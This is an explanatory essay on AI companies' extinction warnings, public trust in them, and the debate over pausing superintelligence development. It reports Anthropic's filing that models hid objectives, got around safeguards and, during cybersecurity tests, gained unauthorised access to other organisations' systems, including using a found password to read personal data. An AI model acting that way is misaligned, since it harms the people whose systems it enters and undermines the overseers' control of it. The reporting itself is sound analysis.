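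Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity on the same text. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone.

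On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI exceeds human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In the same statement, they said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

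Amodei similarly promised in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both promises are about extreme situations and, as worded, let the company judge whether one has arrived. Outsiders can't use either promise to tell whether the company should already have stopped.

Anthropic answered OpenAI on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also warned that loss was easy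 to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

This exchange was unusually open, since companies rarely publish such data, but it was hard for most people to follow. A voter could not have learned from a loss curve whether either company had become less likely to cause extinction since September.

### Today's models and tomorrow's

In a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic judged that its current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. A month later Hubinger, its head of alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The two claims are compatible because the report was about models that existed in July, while Hubinger's forecast also covered models not yet built. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. Anyone who expects the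 danger to come from superintelligence would put the risk below 1% in the first year and above it in later years.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

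If METR is right, the low risk depends on the models' limitations and could disappear as the models improve. A company's statement that its current models pose a low risk is therefore weak reassurance about the next ones. It would be stronger if the company had reliable safeguards, which it could expect to protect people from somewhat more capable models too.

Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted its August report before publishing it. In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, which matters because faster research would bring more dangerous systems sooner. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.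 This is a plausible reason, since publishing the information might worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected the evidence, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

In September, Anthropic released figures for a general audience in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

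### Anthropic's securities filing

In the prospectus for its initial public offering, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from sufficiently advanced AI. Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

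ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted the full sentence, which is heavily qualified. Anthropic reported the concerns without saying whether it shared them, and described the danger as arising if developers failed to use appropriate safeguards. It gave no probability in that sentence, but Hubinger had given one and admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence.

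Anthropic was more direct about how things could go wrong:

- AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", whether because of misalignment, errors in specifying their goals, or self-preserving behaviour.
- Its safeguards were "incomplete", and people or models had already got around some of them.
- Models were getting better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they were might decline.
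- Claude wrote much of the company's code and did a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator and accessed someone's personal information. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

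News coverage emphasised the length of Anthropic's risk section. It took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills put it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. But length is a poor guide to how worried Anthropic is about extinction, because much of the section covers ordinary business matters such as staff, regulation and the cost of computing. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words to describe its risks, though few people think quantum computers could cause extinction.

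Before the filing, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had given up little by talking about existential risk, and that doing so had even helped it stand out from its competitors. Unlike a post on X, however, a prospectus is signed by the company's officers and directors, and investors can sue over important omissions or false statements in it. The company therefore faces much more legal danger from leaving a risk out than from including it, so the mention of extinction is better evidence that the company and its lawyers consider extinction a serious possibility than that they think it likely.

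Disclosing a risk also does not commit a company to reducing it. Anthropic admitted in the filing that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, and that its success depended largely on developing the best models. In September, The Straits Times had reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) that Anthropic planned to tell investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it needed to keep releasing new models.

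### Who sees the warnings

How much a person knows about the companies' views depends a great deal on where they hear about them.

| Channel | Likely audience | How specific | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement (2023) | News audiences worldwide | Names extinction, with no probability or date | None |
| Interviews | The outlet's audience, then readers of headlines | Often a number, usually for a vaguely defined disaster | None |
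| Staff posts | Users of X, then news audiences | Hubinger gave an event, a probability and a period | None, since the authors spoke for themselves |
| Amodei's essays | People who follow AI, then news audiences | Detailed causes, scenarios and proposals | Embedded evaluators |
| Risk reports | Specialists and officials | Detailed about current models, partly redacted | Describe safeguards already in use |
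| Testimony to Congress | Legislators, then news audiences | Varies with the questions | Mostly requests for new laws |
| Securities filing | Investors and financial journalists | Detailed causes, heavily qualified | None, but the company is legally liable for accuracy |

Most people will only read summaries of the longer documents, if they read about them at all. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*) and would take more than an hour to read. Coxon's seven posts took about a minute to read and reached far more people than most policy documents do.

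The companies have warned legislators since at least 2023. Two weeks before the Statement on AI Risk, Altman told a Senate committee that if the technology "goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", a phrase that could describe anything from a recession to extinction. Amodei testified in July 2023, and his September 2026 essay cites that testimony as an example of Anthropic's support for regulation. Testimony could produce specific answers, because senators can ask follow-up questions and lying to Congress is a crime, but witnesses can still choose vague wording.

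Advertising reaches people who would never read an essay or watch a hearing, and its message has been very different. OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial, in February 2025, presented ChatGPT as the latest in a series of human achievements that included fire, the wheel and the Moon landing. More than 120 million Americans watched the game. Later that year Anthropic ran a campaign called "Keep thinking" that promoted Claude as a partner for people with hard problems. Neither company mentioned extinction in these advertisements. Drug companies in the United States must include a medicine's major risks in television advertisements, but AI companies face no equivalent rule.

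## Do people believe the companies' warnings?

About half of Americans think AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% think the warnings are marketing. In September 2026, 74% of adults had little or no trust in those leaders, so many people must think the warnings are sincere even though they distrust the people giving them.

The figures on sincerity come from the Politico poll of September 13–15. The Express Tribune reported that those who called the warnings marketing thought they were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. About a quarter of respondents called the warnings neither sincere nor marketing. Landymore concluded that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", which overstates the result, since only about half of respondents thought the warnings were sincere. Both reports compared Harris and Trump voters on the risk and on a pause, but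 not on sincerity. The two groups were equally likely to call AI's destruction of humanity almost certain, but this is only weak evidence that they agree about the leaders' motives.

In the same poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 13% of respondents saw that risk without saying the leaders were sincere. The poll began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which may have affected the answers.

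### Trust in AI companies

A Quinnipiac University poll less than two weeks later found that 45% of adults trusted the leaders of AI companies "not at all", 29% "not so much", 21% some and 3% a lot. If both polls are accurate, at least 24% of American adults think the warnings are sincere but distrust the leaders, because the share who think the warnings are sincere and the 74% who distrust the leaders add up to about 124%.

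Trust in companies that use AI is similarly low. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30, and from 41% to 35% among Republicans, the most trusting political group. The question covered all businesses, including banks and shops, so it is only a rough guide to trust in the companies that build advanced AI.

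Many people know little about the individuals involved, so some of Quinnipiac's respondents were probably judging technology bosses in general. In a poll published by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026), 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Among those with an opinion, 53% viewed Altman unfavourably and 60% viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably.

British opinion of AI companies is negative too. Three in five Britons don't like them, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

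In May 2026 CBS News asked about motives: "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents answered yes or no to each of four endings.

| AI companies encourage AI's use to… | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
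| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

At least 49% of adults thought the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. Most people evidently don't see the companies as simply good or bad, although respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised all four figures.

### Believing someone you distrust

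A question about trust combines several judgements. A person might think Amodei is honest about the danger but still expect Anthropic to put its own interests first, or doubt its competence to prevent a disaster. Most people would believe a tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes cause cancer, but they wouldn't want that executive to write the rules on smoking.

The admission is convincing because it seems to hurt the person making it. If a warning helps the company instead, it is weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much weaker:

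odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. They also think company leaders would be 90% likely to warn of a real danger and 30% likely to warn of an imaginary one. A warning should then triple their odds to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. A cynic who also starts at 10% but thinks the leaders would be 90% likely to warn either way should stay at 10%. So if the warnings are pure marketing, people should ignore them and judge the danger on other evidence, rather than conclude that it is imaginary.

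### Who should set the rules?

People who distrust AI companies tend to want outside oversight of them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, so at least 60% both supported those standards and distrusted the companies' leaders.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Adults ranked technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, but those who knew least about what AI can do ranked the companies first.

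In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, both parties' voters wanted the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide AI's future (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had run unsuccessfully for Congress against the AI industry's opposition. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, so the result is weak evidence of which institution voters would trust with the job.

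Most Americans also doubt the government. In the May survey, 67% thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes Republicans as divided, and the detailed results show that 80% of Democrats were doubtful. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

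Much of this doubt seems to be about the government doing too little. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said the Trump administration and Congress are not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want". People like her could distrust the current government and still want it to regulate.

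### The case against the warnings

Critics accuse the companies of using talk of extinction to advertise AI, to distract people from the harm it already does, or to get the regulation they want.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings are advertising. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars. AI costs enormous sums and its business model is unproven, so investors need to believe that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and saying that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. He also points out that similar alarm in 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

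This shows that the companies have a motive, but not that they act on it. The success of ChatGPT could explain the investment after 2023 just as well. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and that the leaders may not intend their warnings as a sales pitch, so his argument is compatible with the view, held by half of Americans, that the warnings are sincere. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and calls extinction a fantasy that insiders use to present their work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment.

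If the warnings are marketing, they are probably aimed at investors rather than customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) argued that portraying AI as dangerous frightens consumers but helps AI companies raise money, because it suggests that only a few of them can build it safely. It cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found more reassuring themes, such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs.

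Some critics say the warnings distract people from other problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says the neglected story is that American regulators no longer function. The public is not obviously ignoring present harms, which worry more people than extinction does. But polls of the public can't show whether journalists and legislators, who have limited time, are neglecting other problems.

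A different complaint is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can benefit from expensive safety requirements if smaller competitors can't afford to meet them. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) considers extinction a less immediate danger than the people building AI deciding how they are governed. His essay first appeared just before Amodei proposed that leading companies agree on safety standards. Within days, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body, according to a headline in The Express Tribune.

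Even sincere warnings about AI could lead to regulatory capture, with rules that mainly protect the largest companies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. However, in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers. Their opposition is evidence against a plan to win regulation of any kind, but it is consistent with a preference for rules they help to write.

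### Replies to the critics

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all three accusations "clearly false". He is not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI could go catastrophically wrong. His evidence is mostly about whether the warnings are sincere.

**Some warnings are older than the companies.** In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He did not work in technology at the time. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety.

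These records are strong evidence that neither man invented the danger to sell his company's products, but business interests could still influence what they say about it today. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, but in 2026 he joined the calls for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind as the technology changed, though a critic could say he changed his message to suit the company.

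**Independent scientists give the same warning.** Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have warned of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, even though he runs a $3 billion AI company and would have a reason to warn of extinction if doing so were simply a good way to sell AI.

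If the warnings were marketing, other technology executives would also give them. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Their statements are weaker evidence against the marketing explanation, because companies that promise to build superintelligence have more to gain from making it sound powerful than companies that sell chips or advertising do.

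The scientists' agreement is the most useful reply for someone trying to judge the danger, because it gives reasons for concern that don't depend on anything the companies say. It doesn't prove that the scientists are right. It also does little to answer the argument about regulatory capture, because Bengio could be right about extinction and Anthropic and OpenAI could still have asked for rules that served their own interests.

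**Some employees have given up jobs and money.** Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Alexander thinks Coxon also probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Bode points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have given up more in future earnings than in wealth he already had.

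Kokotajlo's case is the strongest of these because he risked money he had already earned. Someone who wanted only to promote OpenAI would not have done that. But a resignation is evidence only that the employee who resigned is sincere. The company's executives may not be, and the employee can still be wrong.

### Messengers people trust

Americans trust AI researchers at universities most on AI safety, followed by international bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Other trusted sources included independent technology journalists and AI researchers at nonprofits. The survey's summary does not mention former employees of AI companies, and the survey predates Coxon's resignation.

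People who scored lowest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at nonprofits. People enthusiastic about superhuman AI also trusted the companies. These two groups might therefore be the most likely to believe a company's warning.

One in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), Republican women (31%) and people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%). The people most worried about AI were thus more likely than average to trust nobody on its safety, not even the scientists who share their concern.

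## Why do campaigners say the companies should be challenged, and what do the companies answer?

Campaigners say that AI companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of death that nobody agreed to, and that no other industry could do the same. Company leaders accept that the risk is real, but answer that less careful developers would carry on if careful ones stopped, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. Campaigners want development to stop until someone shows that superintelligence is safe, while the companies intend to continue unless they become convinced that it can't be.

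### The campaigners' argument

Five groups have made the case in detail. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI is an international network of volunteers who hold protests and lobby politicians. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances to AI companies' offices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was an early centre of technical work on aligning superintelligence and now wants governments to halt its development.

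The groups differ in emphasis, but their texts add up to this argument:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and their own leaders and researchers say that it could kill everyone.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and the companies are not on course to find out in time.
3. The people whose lives are at stake have not consented.
4. Society does not let any other industry impose a risk like this.
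5. The companies therefore owe the public a halt until they can prove their systems safe, or at least a democratic decision about whether to continue.
6. Competition keeps the companies from halting voluntarily, and politicians will not make them halt without public pressure, so citizens should demand it.

ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* relies on the companies' own admissions, and concludes that they consider the benefits of superintelligence worth the risk of extinction. Dario Amodei would dispute that, because he thinks the danger would exist with or without Anthropic. MIRI considers control the main problem, and says that the leading companies are on track to build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment. Its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act soon. The rest of the case for challenging the companies holds at a much lower figure,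 since even a 1% chance of killing everyone would raise the question of consent.

Campaigners appeal to citizens partly because a member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support.

### Who has consented?

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Both remarks appear in the announcement of the institute's 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* by Hardin (2026).

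The institute's survey does not show that. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. But 34% would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable, and slow, heavily regulated development was more popular than a pause. Most Americans have not agreed to the way companies develop AI now, but many would probably agree to development under strict rules.

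Consent is also hard to define for a risk that everyone shares. If every person had to agree, a single refusal could stop a power station or a motorway, and societies usually settle such matters collectively. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive decides which risks are tolerable, gives the example of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where industrial installations could have caused a major accident among people living nearby. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. The residents did not each consent, but elected politicians had seen an estimate of the risk and took responsibility for accepting it.

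A company could reply that voters have consented, in a sense, by electing governments that allow AI development. That consent is weak, because few people base their vote on AI and most American voters think the government isn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Campaigners want a decision more like the one on Canvey Island, made openly and about this risk in particular.

Extinction would kill people in every country, and Americans cannot consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence, but does not specify which public.

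### How much risk may other industries impose?

In its *FAQ*, PauseAI compares AI to a new aeroplane whose engineers think it has a 14% chance of crashing, and asks whether the reader would board. The 14% is the mean of AI researchers' estimates, which is well above the median. Estimates like these usually cover a century or leave the period open, while a flight lasts a few hours, so the comparison makes AI sound more immediately dangerous than the researchers meant. However, the public cannot opt out of AI the way a passenger can refuse to board.

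British safety rules allow a more careful comparison. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the risk of death to 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society", and to 1 in 1,000 for workers, who have more choice about taking it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance is the same each year, and a person has a 90% chance of surviving all ten, the yearly risk is:

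1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05%

That is about 105 times the limit. The same method works for other estimates:

| Estimate | Risk per year | Compared with the limit for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% within a decade | 1.05% | 105 times higher |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean: 14.4% within 100 years | 0.16% | 16 times higher |
| AI researchers in 2023, median: 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 5 times higher |
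| Yann LeCun: below 0.01%, no period given | Below 0.01% | Within the limit |
| Deaths from gas in Britain, 1994–99 (counted) | 0.00007% | About 150 times lower |

The researchers' figures include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so their estimates for extinction alone would be lower. Even so, only LeCun's view would clearly satisfy the British rule. HSE puts a person's risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and Hubinger's estimate would roughly double that.

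The comparison is imperfect because the rule was not written for AI. HSE calls its figures guidelines and applies them to particular activities, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry. If five companies contributed equally to the risk, each would still be about 21 times over the limit.

The limit also doesn't account for how many people would die together. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, HSE considers a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, lowered that frequency for larger accidents in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for extinction, and taking it this far is a little absurd, but it shows that the multiple of 105 leaves out the number of people who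 could die at once, which is what worries campaigners most about AI risk.

### A personal estimate is not a measurement

One objection to Hubinger's figure is that it is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc pointed out. HSE could calculate the risk from gas by counting deaths, but there are no past AI-caused extinctions from which to calculate the risk from AI. PauseAI reports that estimates from AI safety researchers run from 2% to 97%, which is too wide a range to trust any one estimate.

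Regulators set limits for disasters that have never happened. HSE first proposed its limits for nuclear power stations, whose designers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence this way, so the objection that "105 times" is not a measured result is correct.

The risk may still be unacceptable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that LeCun's estimate is right for the next decade and a 10% chance that Hubinger's is. Their estimate should then be about 1% for the decade, which is 10 times the British limit. They would have to be at least 99% sure that LeCun is right to get below the limit. Anyone could use this kind of averaging to stop anything by making a frightening enough claim, so the claim needs some support first. In this case, the support comes from people who build the technology and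 from leading scientists who don't work for them.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares AI with the first nuclear test in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before that test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that AI scientists have no such calculation to offer. The example also counts against the claim that nobody has ever imposed such a risk, since the physicists did not ask the public either, although they had good reason to think the danger was negligible.

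Campaigners argue about who should have to provide evidence of safety. PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job* puts the burden of proof on the builders. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, told ControlAI that developers could not comply with any effective regulation today because they don't understand what they are building. Stop AI (2025) goes further, demanding proof of "absolute safety". No technology could meet that standard, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not ask for it.

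### "A rival would build it anyway"

The companies' best-known answer is that stopping would not prevent superintelligence. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Stanciuc describes the industry as in a trap where everybody seems to believe in the danger, but stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least.

This answer is strong if a developer's care makes a large difference. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing extinction and a careless rival 20%. If the careful company stops, and the chance that the rival builds superintelligence anyway is *q*, the total risk is *q* × 20%, so continuing is safer only if *q* is above 50%. But if nobody can control superintelligence, both developers would be equally dangerous, and stopping is safer whenever the rival might fail or stop too.

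ControlAI takes the second view, that the only winner of a race would be the superintelligence itself. So the disagreement about China is partly about whether anyone can control the technology. The example also leaves out how the race affects safety. Amodei admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, which gives everyone less time to learn how to build AI safely.

PauseAI proposes a treaty to deal with the problem of rivals. It argues that the Chinese government, which keeps tight control over its society, has even more reason to fear AI that it can't control. Stop AI wants to halt American companies first, because they lead the race, and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully if necessary. It has "faith that they will want what we want". That seems optimistic, because the one poll of Chinese opinion on the 2023 letter found that 27% supported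 a pause.

### Should careful companies be at the frontier?

Amodei claims that Anthropic is less dangerous than its rivals, and he thinks it also makes them safer through what he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

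There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. But Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. So Anthropic could stay a little behind its competitors and keep some of its good influence while speeding up the field less.

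Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that good intentions can survive competition. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei, he writes, was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI, by contrast, said it would hold off on its own share sale that year while it continued its safety work.

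Karpf also criticises the plan for evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose large fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. They would need skills similar to those of Anthropic's staff, and Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that many evaluators would eventually apply to work there if they earned far less. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

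In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, which answers part of this criticism. A law could give the evaluators authority, but it would also have to specify who pays them and whether they may take jobs at the companies they have inspected.

### Safety research and the benefits of AI

Another argument for continuing is that researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

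This objection was reasonable in 2023, though the open letter also proposed using the time to write shared safety rules, which did not require better models. It is a poor objection now, because existing models would remain available during a pause and Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers might still miss problems that appear only in more capable systems, so the objection would become somewhat stronger again once they had learned what they could from current ones.

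Amodei has more personal reasons to care about AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a delay.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, postponing its cures by a year would result in 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and expects the delay to reduce it greatly should therefore accept the delay, but LeCun should not, because he thinks the entire risk is smaller than 0.4%.

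British safety policy would not permit the trade at such high levels of risk. HSE weighs costs against benefits for moderate risks, but for the highest ones it relies mainly on fairness and does not let a large benefit to society justify an extreme danger to the people exposed. Several signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement add that superintelligence is unnecessary, because narrower AI tools could cure diseases. They may be too confident, since nobody knows how much of the medical progress Amodei hopes for would require more general systems.

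### Does a call to slow down concede the point?

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that development should slow down. A company could slow down by itself at any time, as ABC News noted, but each wants its competitors to slow down too. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and investors, and the dangerous systems would arrive almost as soon.

That explains why one company might not stop, but it is not an argument against a government stopping all of them. Campaigners have long used the same reasoning to call for government action. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that researchers continued because they believed others would replace them if they quit. He concluded that the rest of humanity had to solve the industry's collective action problem, in which each participant does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off.

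Amodei's plan for other countries also starts with modest steps. He thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. If he is right, a slowdown is easier to negotiate than a pause, because no country has to give up its lead.

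By calling for a slower pace, the leaders conceded that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, that competition is partly to blame, and that one company's voluntary caution is not enough. Amodei also wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". These points are important to the campaigners' case and make it harder to dismiss any limit on development as impossible.

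The leaders did not concede that the public may refuse the technology, and a say in how companies use it is less than a say in whether they build it. Amodei would stop only if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so under his rule uncertainty is a reason to continue carefully, while under PauseAI's it is a reason to stop. The choice of rule matters a great deal because Anthropic, according to Hubinger, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

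Amodei's optimism is therefore the weakest part of his case. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does explain that a responsible developer would train models carefully, examine how they work and hold them back if something looks wrong. But he gives little reason to think these steps would be enough for a system more capable than its makers.

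### Should worried employees resign?

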